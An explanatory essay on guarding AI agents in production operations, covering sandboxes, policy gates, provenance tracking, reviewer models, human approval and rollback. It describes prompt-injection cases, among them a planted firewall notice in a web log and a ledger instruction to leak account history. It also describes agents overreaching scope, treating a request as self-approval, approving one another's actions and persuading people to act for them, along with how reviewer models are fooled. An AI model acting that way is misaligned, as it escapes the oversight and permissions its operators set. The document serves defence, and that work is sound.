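The shop would rebuild the sandbox for each session and delete it afterwards, along with anything an attacker had planted there. Like a disposable test environment, the sandbox would have no production credentials and no route to production, and it could reach only approved outside addresses. Commands could write only to a working folder, and the agent must not be able to edit the list of addresses. GitHub routes an agent's web traffic through a proxy that enforces such a list, and the set-up process drops its permission to change the routing before it starts the agent.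 The engineers could then copy a few hours of database logs into the sandbox, with customers' details removed, and let the model search them freely.

GitHub (2026) also offers a sandbox for commands that its Copilot assistant runs on a developer's own machine. The sandbox can restrict access to files, the network and credentials, and a company can impose settings that its developers cannot weaken. This improves on an unrestricted shell, but the developer's machine is not disposable and may hold production credentials, so the protection depends on a policy that correctly excludes them.

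Commands in a sandbox can still misuse whatever the sandbox can reach. A manipulated agent could upload the logs to an approved address, as a researcher showed with Claude Cowork. GitHub warns that its proxy for model traffic does not protect against other code in the agent's container. A malicious script there might be able to use the project's access to the model without seeing the key.

The model also has to get its findings out of the sandbox. If it writes a clean-up script there and the executor runs that script on the live database, the model can indirectly run arbitrary code, as it could with `run_command`. The model can instead request an operation already on the list. If none fits, it can put the script in a pull request for an engineer to review.

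## Checking each request before it runs

At 03:00 the shop's agent requests a 700 GB volume. A request for 7,000 GB would be just as well formed, and the model could generate an equally sensible reason for it. The policy gate has to distinguish the two requests without relying on the model's description of the disk.

### From request to decision

The gate works through each request in order.

1. **Form.** It confirms that every field is present and has the right type, and it rejects fields it does not recognise.
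2. **Requester and task.** It takes the session identity that the harness or broker attached and looks up who or what started the task, and which operations and targets the task covers.
3. **True state.** It reads the facts that matter from the system itself. The volume's size comes from the cloud provider, because the model's figure may be out of date, mistaken or planted.
4. **Rules.** It applies the team's rules for that operation.
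5. **Decision.** It returns allow, ask or deny. "Ask" sends the request to a person.

If a field is missing, a reading fails or no rule covers the request, the gate denies it. The shop's rule for enlarging a volume looks like this:

```
rule for enlarge_volume:
    deny if any field is missing, unknown or of the wrong type
    deny if the request has expired
    deny if this session does not cover the target volume

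    size, used = read from the cloud provider
    recent     = enlargements of this volume in the past 24 hours,
                 read from the audit ledger
    deny if either reading failed

    deny if new_size_gb is not larger than size
    deny if used is less than 80% of size
    ask  if recent is not empty
    ask  if new_size_gb is more than 1.5 × size
    otherwise allow
```

The gate stops at the first line that applies. Tonight the provider reports a 500 GB volume that is 92% full, and the ledger shows no enlargement since yesterday. Enlarging it to 700 GB is a 40% increase, so the gate allows it. A request for 7,000 GB would go to a person, even if the model claimed that the volume was already 5,000 GB, because the rule uses the provider's figure.

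If the gate checks two requests at the same time, it may find an empty history for both, so it has to handle them one at a time and record the first before it considers the next. The request must also stay the same after the check, or an agent could get approval for a harmless request and then change the target. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock has the software freeze the complete request, then check and execute that frozen copy.

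The gate's inputs need protection as well. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) divides control of them among several parties other than the model. The operator lists the permitted tools, each tool's author rates how much harm a call could do, and whoever starts the task sets the maximum rating allowed. An outside service then decides whether the caller may access the specific resource, and the gate treats a timeout as a refusal.

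Designers disagree about what to tell the model after a refusal. Guerin and Guerin return only a generic failure, so that a manipulated model cannot learn the policy by trial and error. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer path without trying to work around the block. In that system, a person takes over after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

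When a fixed rule blocks a request, giving the reason seems better. An attacker who learns that the limit is 750 GB still can't exceed it. An agent that can't tell a refusal from a fault may look for another way in, as PocketOS's agent did after its credential mismatch. Keeping the reason secret matters more when the check is a judgement that clever wording might change.

### Sovereign Agentic Loops

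In *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (April 2026), He and Yu built and timed a gate of this kind for cloud infrastructure. Their design hides real account numbers and network addresses from the model by replacing them with temporary labels such as `Node-A7x`, but it preserves the dependencies between machines. The model returns an action, a label, any parameters and a justification, and the gate converts the label back into the real target.

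Each request then has to pass a policy check and a consistency check. For the policy check, the prototype uses Open Policy Agent, an open-source program for evaluating rules, to enforce limits such as a ban on deleting production databases. The consistency check compares the model's justification with live measurements. For example, a request to shut down a server because of high processor use fails if processor use is at 15%. A request that passes both checks gets a short-lived credential for that one action.

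He and Yu ran 10,000 simulated requests through the prototype, 2,500 of them unsafe. The policy check stopped 2,325 of the unsafe ones (93%) and the consistency check stopped the other 175 (7%). All 7,500 routine requests went through. The gate added a median of 12.4 milliseconds, and 21.7 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, far less than a model takes to write a request.

The delay is a more useful result than the perfect score, because the researchers generated the unsafe requests themselves, and every one either broke a rule or contradicted the measurements. A request can be wrong without doing either. For example, a request to purge the wrong records could correctly cite the fact that the orders disk is 92% full.

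The design's formal guarantee also assumes that every change goes through the gate. He and Yu would ensure this by keeping on the gate's side every credential that can make changes, but a single forgotten token, like the one at PocketOS, would let a change bypass the gate. The guarantee also assumes that the gate has all the information it needs to judge whether a request is safe. Much of the difficulty lies in meeting this second assumption, because a team often doesn't know in advance which fact will matter. At DataTalks.Club, it was which state file Terraform had loaded, and nobody had thought to check.

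The consistency check is a good idea, but most teams can implement it more simply. The shop's rule requires the volume to be at least 80% full, so the gate can check that fact directly instead of interpreting the model's prose.

### Harmless steps that add up

He and Yu's policy check applies to each request without regard to earlier ones. The shop's rule covers the previous 24 hours, which is still too short. Suppose a faulty program filled the disk as fast as it grew, and the agent added 50% every day. Seven permitted requests would take the volume from 500 GB to more than 8,500 GB. The engineers therefore add a line that sends any request to grow the volume beyond 1,000 GB to a person, however slowly it reached that size.

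Cumulative limits work for anything a program can count, such as money spent or records read, but they do not catch harm that comes from combining different operations. An agent may have good reasons to read a company's accounts and to open a support case with a supplier. If it does both, it can send the accounts to the supplier.

Silverlock's model deals with such combinations by checking every action against the agent's identity, its task and what the task has already accessed. When a task starts, the system limits the agent to operations that the approved template for this kind of task allows and that the person or service behind it is also entitled to perform. During the task, permissions can be removed but not added. A mechanism called the Trust Ratchet removes some whenever the agent reads protected data, and these are restored only if someone authorises a new task.

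An agent can read a table and send it elsewhere within moments, so the harness releases the protected data only after every component that enforces the rules, including the network controls, has confirmed the new restrictions.

Silverlock describes an agent that reconciles a company's accounts each night. It collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. It is also allowed to open support cases with the processor. The report counts as protected, so the ratchet closes the routes to the processor and its support desk before the agent sees any of it. The agent then reads a ledger in which someone has planted an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. It tries to comply, and the harness blocks the request. Opening a support case was within the original ceiling, so a gate that checked only the current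 request would have allowed it.

The agent can still post its summary, but only in a fixed format with a status and some totals. With no free-text field, it has nowhere to put the account history.

These restrictions will block some legitimate work. An agent that needs the support desk after reading the report has to wait for a new task. Silverlock also concedes that data could leak if an attacker takes over an approved destination, and that nobody yet has a complete solution for an agent that serves people with different permissions. The article describes an architecture but reports no tests of it.

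### Where the arguments came from

While looking for whatever is writing 6 GB an hour, the shop's agent reads the web server's log. One entry records a stranger's request for a page address worded to look like a notice from the operations team. According to the notice, the archive server has moved to 203.0.113.45, and the firewall needs a new opening before old orders can go there.

The shop lets the agent request firewall openings, subject to a person's approval, so that it can free disk space by moving old orders elsewhere, which is a reasonable approach. The agent requests an opening to an address that a stranger chose. The operation is still permitted, the fields are valid and the disk is nearly full.

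The gate rejects the request without waking anyone. Its rule for firewall openings only allows addresses in the shop's inventory of its own servers. 203.0.113.45 isn't in that inventory, and the agent cannot edit the inventory to add it. A lookup like this is the simplest defence when the team can list the acceptable values in advance. Otherwise, the gate may need to check a value's provenance, meaning where the value came from.

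CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks where data comes from as an agent runs. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to email the latest outage report to the on-call engineer. The model writes a short program to find the report, look up the address and send the email. It does this before anyone has opened the report, so text planted there cannot add a step. An interpreter then runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the recipient's address had come from the text of the report, the policy could block the email or require the engineer's confirmation.

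*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as banking and email with planted instructions. None of the attacks CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. It completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for.

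CaMeL did far worse on a newer benchmark, *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), completing none of its 60 tasks. In these tasks, an agent has to revise its plan after reading something, such as a web page with an instruction to log in first. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning, so the earlier benchmark hardly tested it. Diagnosing a fault is mostly replanning, since nobody can plan a whole investigation before reading the first log. CaMeL's approach is better suited to procedures whose steps an operations team already knows.

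Provenance tracking also depends on correct labels. As Narisetty and colleagues point out, these systems generally trust whatever the user types, so a stranger's error message is wrongly labeled as trusted when an engineer pastes it in. Data can also leak without appearing in any argument. CaMeL's developers showed that an attacker could learn something from whether the program stopped with an error.

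*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks up where a call's arguments came from without fixing the plan in advance. It freezes each call just before it runs and matches the arguments against values that have already appeared in the session. It also works out what the call would do and checks whether the user's original request authorises it. Text that the model reads or writes later cannot widen this authority. Across eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. It reduced task completion by at most three percentage points.

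When the researchers tested PACE's components separately, most of the security came from comparing an action's effects with the user's request, and less came from tracing the origins of its arguments. Teams that cannot rebuild their agents around an interpreter can therefore put most of their effort into stating what each task permits. They can check origins only for the few arguments where a value chosen by a stranger would do real harm, such as network addresses and email recipients.

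A gate cannot trace the origin of some arguments. The model arrived at 700 GB by its own reasoning, and a gate that has access only to the model's inputs and outputs cannot be used to determine whether a planted sentence influenced the number. The 50% limit applies whether or not one did.

### Rules that fit the task

An agent needs to send email when its task is to update a colleague, but not when its task is to summarise an inbox. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that one set of rules for every task will be too loose for some tasks and too strict for others. The Progent system writes a new set for each task.

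A language model reads the user's request and drafts rules that allow or forbid particular tools with particular arguments. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against these rules. It applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks anything that no rule allows. As the agent gathers more information, the model can propose changes to the rules. If the agent finds that its user's name on the chat service Slack is `alice`, the model might propose restricting messages to that name.

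Since planted text could influence these proposals, Progent checks them with a solver, a program that can prove statements in logic. The solver determines whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If so, someone has to approve the change; otherwise it takes effect automatically. Only 6% of the changes in the AgentDojo tests needed approval.

Progent has stopped most attacks in every published test, but it has often stopped the agent's work too. The tests in the table used different models, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

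| System and benchmark | Tested by | Tasks completed, without → with the system | Successful attacks, without → with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | Its developers | 84% → 77% | None with CaMeL |
| CaMeL, AgentDyn | Li and colleagues | 10–60% → 0% | 12–38% → 0% |
| Progent, AgentDojo | Shi and colleagues | Little change | 39.9% → 1.0% |
| Progent, part of AgentDojo, small model | Narisetty and colleagues | 45% → 27% | 25.8% → 4.2% |
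| Progent, AgentDyn | Li and colleagues | 10–60% → 3–25% | 12–38% → under 2% |

In the first Progent row, the software approved every proposed expansion, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attacks succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues, who work at a security startup that builds similar tools, also tried an attack that disguised the harmful step as routine and already authorised. This attack did no better than the standard one, but they caution that it may have been weak.

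The *AgentDyn* tasks involve more tools and more steps. According to Li and colleagues, the model that writes Progent's rules had trouble choosing the right permissions when there were many tools, and its errors accumulated until the rules blocked nearly everything useful. Progent is also not designed to stop an attack that stays within what the task permits.

An operations team can avoid some of this because its tasks recur. The shop's engineers can write a template for disk alerts in advance, so a model doesn't have to invent rules at three in the morning. The template might allow reading metrics and logs, enlarging the affected volume and, with a person's approval, purging old records or opening a route to the archive server. A template for slow web pages would allow none of those changes. Silverlock also recommends templates, because the number of policies then grows with the kinds of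 task rather than the number of runs.

Templates need revision, and the gate's records can help identify what to change. A permission that nobody has used in months may be unnecessary, and a refusal that keeps causing failed repairs may point to a missing permission. But Silverlock warns that an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and that a permission may go unused because it covers a rare emergency. A person should decide whether to change a template, and any change should apply only to future tasks.

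### A second model as reviewer

Even a good template fails to catch some requests that any colleague would question. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Another model, which reviews Claude Code's actions before they run, caught the mismatch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists this as one of three incidents the reviewer prevented inside the company.

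This reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because planted text usually arrives that way. As a result, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

In an early evaluation, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overreaching. In most of the cases it missed, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

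The reviewer still does much better than a person clicking through prompts. Anthropic slipped one clearly dangerous command into the work of each of 1,053 paid testers, and 13.6% of the testers stopped it. The reviewer stopped 89% of the same commands. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, it missed 7% of a separate set of adversarial attacks.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found much higher miss rates in an independent study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, which gave three coding agents development and operations tasks. The reviewing models approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

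The two sets of results are compatible because the actions were so different. Anthropic's testers saw obviously dangerous commands. Yang and colleagues mostly recorded ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target, such as deleting a colleague's old test files when the user was allowed to delete only their own. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the user's request nor any tool output stated the rule the action broke.

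The researchers then added a sentence to each request that named the permitted environment, owner and component. The reviewers' miss rate on those 132 actions fell from 67–92%, depending on the product, to 8–26%, and they also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. These results support writing the scope down more than they support relying on a reviewer. Once someone has stated which owner's files an agent may delete, ordinary software can check each file's owner and give the same answer every time.

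A reviewing model may judge the same action differently each time. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions on three occasions and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Using a stronger model did not reliably help, and misses did not fall in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict on the actions that reached the second stage of review, and Claude Code blocks an action when it receives no verdict. In another set of tasks, the same behaviour raised the number of legitimate actions blocked from 23 to 134 out of 224.

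Narisetty and colleagues note that planted instructions can also mislead a model that screens for them. They cite tests of twelve published model-level defences, most of which failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who knew how the defences worked.

Fixed rules should first decide whether to allow a request, deny it, or ask a person. A reviewing model should then be able to make that decision stricter, but never looser. That way, an attacker who completely fools the reviewer gains only what the rules already allowed. GitHub's detection job works on this principle.

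Under this arrangement, the reviewer's mistakes cause delays, which can be serious during an outage. A mistaken refusal at 03:00, for example, could let the orders disk fill. The shop therefore has its reviewer escalate urgent requests instead of refusing them, and it also escalates them if the reviewer fails to answer.

Claude Code's reviewer has more power than this because it can approve shell commands that no fixed rule covers. That is probably an improvement for a developer who would otherwise approve everything by reflex. But Anthropic has added categories of action that the reviewer is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service, and still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

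The shop's agent also submits a request to purge archived orders, and the rules return "ask". The reviewer might refuse the request because the date range includes last month's orders. If it finds nothing wrong, the result is still "ask", and an engineer has to decide.

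## Asking a person to approve

The purge request would delete 120 GB of archived orders. The model gave this reason: "Removes old archived records to free disk space. Nobody uses them and we have a backup." If the harness displayed that reason above an Approve button, the engineer would be approving the model's description, but the executor would run the actual request.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its reviewing model, and people who approve actions need similar protection. But showing them only the raw command isn't enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Such uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of the 290 reports the paper analyses.

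### What the approver sees

The shop's gate builds the approval page from the request and from facts that it reads from the database and the backup system.

```
PURGE ARCHIVED ORDERS

Action     Permanently delete archived orders placed
           before 1 January 2019
Where      Production orders database (orders-db)
Affects    38,400,000 records, 120 GB
           Oldest: 4 May 2011    Newest: 31 December 2018
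Effect     Makes room for about 20 hours of new data at the
           current rate. The disk will not look any emptier.
           Customers can no longer see these orders.
Way back   Last night's backup contains all these records.
           Restoring them takes about 4 hours.
           After 10 December there is no way back.
Expires    Today at 12:00
Approvers  On-call engineer and head of finance

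The model's reason (unchecked): Removes old archived records
to free disk space. Nobody uses them and we have a backup.
```

The first two lines state the exact action and its target in words someone in finance can understand. The preview gives the engineer something to compare with the request. If the model had typed 2029 instead of 2019, the preview would show that the newest record was from last month. It also shows that the purge gains only 20 hours, so the purge makes sense only if the shop no longer needs the records. "We have a backup" is true but omits the date the backup expires. The page expires at noon because its facts may soon be out of date.

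*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 about prompts to approve an agent's actions. One interviewee approved an action, but the agent did something they hadn't expected. The paper recommends making an action's consequences and reversibility clearer, and letting people reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, an agent could keep resubmitting a refused request with small changes, such as a slightly different date, until somebody approved it.

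### Tying the approval to the action

The executor runs a procedure some time after the engineer approves a page, so something has to guarantee that the two match. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes an approval that can be used only once and only for one exact piece of content. The shop's version has five steps.

1. **The gate computes a digest.** A digest is a short string that a standard function calculates from some content. Changing a single character of the content produces a different digest, and nobody has a practical way to find other content that matches. The gate computes one from the full request and the procedure that the executor will run. This prevents an approval for one purge from authorising another.
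2. **The approval service records who approved, when, and which digest.** It signs the record with a key that the agent cannot reach, so that the agent cannot forge an approval. The record also tells investigators whom to ask.
3. **The executor recomputes the digest just before it acts.** If anyone has altered the request or the procedure while it was waiting, the digests differ and the executor stops.
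4. **The executor marks the approval as used before it starts.** Otherwise the agent could submit the same approval again next month. If the executor crashes halfway through, somebody has to approve the rest, which is reasonable for a purge.
5. **Silence counts as refusal.** At noon an unanswered request lapses. Without this rule, an agent could get anything through by asking while everyone was asleep.

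The digest has to cover whatever will run. Jing's first version covered only the statement of intent, so someone could get a file approved, swap it for another and have the system run the replacement. A later version allowed replays. Tests exposed both faults, which design review had missed.

A matching digest proves that the instructions are the same, but they can have a different effect if the data has changed, as Grigorev found with his state file. The shop therefore includes the record count and the newest date in the request's expected state, and the executor rechecks both. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of a similar problem with permissions. If software checks them only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an "allow" that is out of date.

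### Approval fatigue

All of these mechanisms protect a decision that the approver may have made in half a second. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

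The company's experiment with paid testers is better evidence, because every tester saw a command that deserved a refusal. They stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The fall is consistent with fatigue, but the early rate is more worrying, since even fresh testers missed about five out of six. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and Anthropic was making the case for its automated reviewer, so the rates may not apply to an engineer looking at a live database. I would still not assume that such an engineer catches most of the commands that should be refused.

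Surveys of working developers show similar results. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did so, too small a gap to count as a difference. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

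Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make people review more carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear more stories and approve faster. Showing the shop's engineers an account of PocketOS is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them review closely.

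### Fewer and better prompts

The obvious remedy is to ask people for approval less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a version of this on 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven actions, and 12 of 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

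Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but they blocked less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized. Still, 18 prompts are too few to tire most people. Many people seem to approve an unrequested action because it looks helpful, and showing them fewer prompts does not fix that.

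Rules save people's attention only when they are enough to decide a request. Overnight, the shop's gate automatically allowed a larger volume and refused a firewall opening, so only the purge request needs a person's approval.

Better approval prompts probably also help. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands. The survey cannot show that the diffs made them careful, but a preview at least gives a careful person something to check.

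Batching replaces many small decisions with one larger one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approving a whole plan instead of responding to step-by-step prompts. The coding agent Devin, for example, has one checkpoint for its plan and another for the resulting pull request. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but the higher rate suggests that people read the plans.

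If the shop's database could only delete the old orders in 40 portions, one approval could reasonably cover all 40, with a digest of the complete list. A batch should contain only actions that have the same kind of effect and can be undone in the same way, because the approver could easily miss a firewall change in the middle of 40 deletions.

The shop asks a second person to approve the most serious actions. The on-call engineer can judge whether the purge will work and whether the backup is sound, but may not know how long the shop must keep its sales records. The head of finance knows that and doesn't need to understand the database. Two engineers would be a weaker check, because each might assume the other had looked properly. The approval service also hides the first person's answer until the second has decided.

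### Who may approve

An agent must not approve its own request. Jing told three models to require explicit approval before doing anything dangerous, and one took "please execute this" as approval. The shop's approval service accepts decisions only from people who have logged in with their own accounts, on devices the agent cannot control. A typed "approved" in a chat channel is not enough, because an agent with access to the channel could type it.

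Agents can also get around the rule by approving one another's requests, a weakness that Jing takes from an industry analysis. The shop's service therefore rejects approvals from any software account, however many agents the request has passed through. The Australian Signals Directorate does suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well when the stakes are high. But agents that share a model may agree on the same mistake.

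A person can be a poor check too. The engineer who launched a task wants it finished, has been reading the agent's explanations for an hour, and may share its mistaken premise, as Grigorev did. In Wu and colleagues' survey, people who gave agents more freedom also more often approved actions without close review. The approver should preferably be someone who has not been involved in the task, knows enough to refuse the request, and has no need to please the person who started it.

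After the Kiro outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. The rule as stated fits this advice, but The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

Accounts differ on what Amazon required after a run of outages on its shopping site in March 2026. The Financial Times, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, quoted a briefing note under which junior and mid-level engineers had to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer followed bad advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

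NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day rule for about 335 critical retail systems. Engineers had to get two people to review a change and record its approval before deploying it. According to the same documents, a change that had skipped formal approval caused an outage on 5 March in which 6.3 million orders were lost. The rule applied to every change to these systems, whether or not AI tools were involved, so this report and Amazon's denial could both be accurate. The reported senior sign-off is harder to reconcile with the denial. Roytburg (2026) concludes in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that AI-assisted changes were getting more scrutiny, whatever Amazon called it.

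A rule that covers every purge is also easier for the shop to enforce than one that covers only AI-assisted purges, because the second rule would require engineers to declare how much a model helped them.

### When there is no time to ask

Approval takes minutes at best, and an outage may cost money every second. The purge can wait until morning because the larger volume gives the shop 40 hours. If the disk were ten minutes from full and nobody answered, the request would lapse and the shop might stop taking orders. That would hurt the shop, but it could start taking orders again, whereas it might never recover a history it deleted by mistake.

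The team can approve foreseeable urgent repairs in advance. The engineers write a procedure with exact operations, limits and a starting condition, much like Ghanem's action envelope. For example, if the orders volume will be full in less than 30 minutes, the executor may pause the nightly reports and enlarge the volume to at most 1,000 GB. Two people approve the text, and the gate stores its digest so that any later edit needs a new approval. During an outage, the agent can ask to start the procedure, but the gate measures the remaining time itself. Because the approval is reusable, the engineers limit it to one use a day and review it every three months. A purge would be unsuitable because nobody can know in advance which records it will delete.

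Some outages fit no procedure, and sometimes the gate itself has failed. For these cases, the shop keeps an emergency account with wide permissions and a route to production that bypasses the gate and the broker. Only an engineer can open it, and they must give a reason. Opening it immediately alerts the rest of the team and gives access for one hour. A separate system records every command, and the engineer cannot delete the record.

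The agent must have no way to open the emergency account, and the engineer must not start an agent from the emergency session, because the agent would inherit its permissions. The model can still read logs and suggest commands for the engineer to type. These rules block direct access, but the model could still persuade the engineer to act for it. Microsoft's agent got a researcher to complete a login for it, and Jing notes that "humans are persuadable". A tired engineer copying commands at 03:00 provides little more checking than an executor without a gate.

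After engineers use the emergency account, a colleague who was not involved reviews the recorded commands the next working day, and the team replaces the account's credentials. If engineers open the account every week, either the list of permitted operations is too short or approvals are too slow, and the team should fix that before emergency access becomes routine.

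## Carrying out, undoing and recording actions

By 10:20 the on-call engineer and the head of finance have both approved the purge, so the executor may delete 38.4 million old orders from the live database. The executor is ordinary software with no model in it. It runs a procedure that the engineers wrote in advance and that the two approvals also cover.

### The executor's procedure

1. **Take a narrow identity.** The vault checks the signed approvals and issues a credential that lasts 90 minutes and can only copy and delete archived orders. The executor has no standing permission to delete anything, so an intruder who breaks into it between jobs gains little.
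2. **Recheck the state.** The executor checks the digests, the record count and the newest date against the approval, and stops if anything differs.
3. **Do a dry run.** It selects the records that the first batch would remove, without removing them. This catches a mistyped table name or a missing permission, but it cannot predict how the shop's other programs will react.
4. **Save a recovery point.** It takes a snapshot of the volume and waits for confirmation that the snapshot is complete. Waghmare and Sufi would have software treat an action as recoverable only after that confirmation. If the snapshot fails, the purge is a different action from the one people approved.
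5. **Act on a small portion.** It deletes 10 GB of orders, a twelfth of the total.
6. **Verify.** It checks that the right number of records has gone and that the shop still works. A success message from the database proves only the first.
7. **Continue or roll back.** A rule in the procedure decides which, so nobody has to improvise.
8. **Give up the identity.** The executor revokes the credential as soon as it finishes, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends for elevated rights, instead of letting it run out.

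Some actions cannot be tried on a small portion first. For example, the executor had to enlarge the volume at 03:00 in one step. When such a change is risky, the team can first try the procedure on a copy of the system.

### The gap between check and use

Suppose the executor counts the records at 10:30:00 and starts deleting five seconds later. In between, an engineer marks a 2018 order as evidence in a dispute with a customer. The count and the newest date are unchanged, so the purge destroys the evidence.

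Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes it in agents, which read something in one step and act on it in a later one, assuming it hasn't changed. The gap can be long when a model has to reason between the two steps, and even longer when a request waits for approval.

A lock closes the gap by preventing anyone else from changing the records until the executor has finished. Everyone else has to wait, which is a good reason to keep batches short on a database that takes orders. The other common method uses version numbers. The database raises a record's number whenever the record changes, and the executor's command deletes the record only if the number hasn't changed since the executor read it. The database compares and deletes in one indivisible step, so the record can't change in between.

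*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested such guards on 16 infrastructure operations by making another program interfere in the gap before the write. The result was unsafe in 45.5% of attempts, both when there was no check and when the check was a separate step before the write. When the database evaluated the check as part of the write, no unsafe writes got through under the conditions the guards were designed for.

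Version checks also block actions when the change to the record was harmless, such as an added note. In these tests they stopped 80% of such attempts. A guard that checked the actual safety conditions stopped none of them, but it missed all five hazards that its conditions did not cover. The shop's disputed order would pass such a guard unless someone had included a condition for disputes. Old orders rarely change, so the shop uses version numbers for the purge and accepts an occasional needless refusal.

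The executor has to keep the version numbers itself. When Zheng and colleagues let models supply the expected version, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, mostly because one small model often gave a different number from the one it was shown.

### Restoring, compensating and delaying

Restoring a saved state is the most complete kind of undo, but it can erase work other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tried two more careful ways of restoring a file. One restored it only if nobody had changed it after the agent did. The other merged the versions, which kept a colleague's changes to a separate paragraph and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. Databases need the same care. In another of their tests, removing a table the agent had created also destroyed a row someone else had added, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

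Compensating means taking a second action that offsets the first, such as refunding a payment or cancelling a booking. Engineers use it when they have no saved state to restore, usually because the change happened in another company's system. The offset may be incomplete, as when a cancellation incurs a fee, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the compensating action can fail. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), compensating is also harder when several agents work at once, because undoing one agent's steps may disturb another's.

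Delaying the irreversible step is often the best choice because it leaves less to undo. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours before deleting a volume. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines all three approaches. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The software makes the bookings immediately but holds the email. If a booking fails, the software cancels the others in reverse order and discards the unsent email.

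The system cleanly completed 57% of a retailer's customer-service tasks when faults were injected into 30% of tool calls. Most alternatives, including one that relied on compensation, completed 0–7%. An alternative that replayed the work from saved checkpoints did about as well as the system, at 53%, but restoring a checkpoint cannot undo an email that has already been sent. In a separate test of sending, the system held back all 500 messages that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should. This depends on someone having correctly labelled sending as irreversible.

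None of these methods can reverse a disclosure, although the shop can replace a leaked password. Sent messages, missed sales and most physical actions cannot be undone either, so the controls on them have to take effect before they happen.

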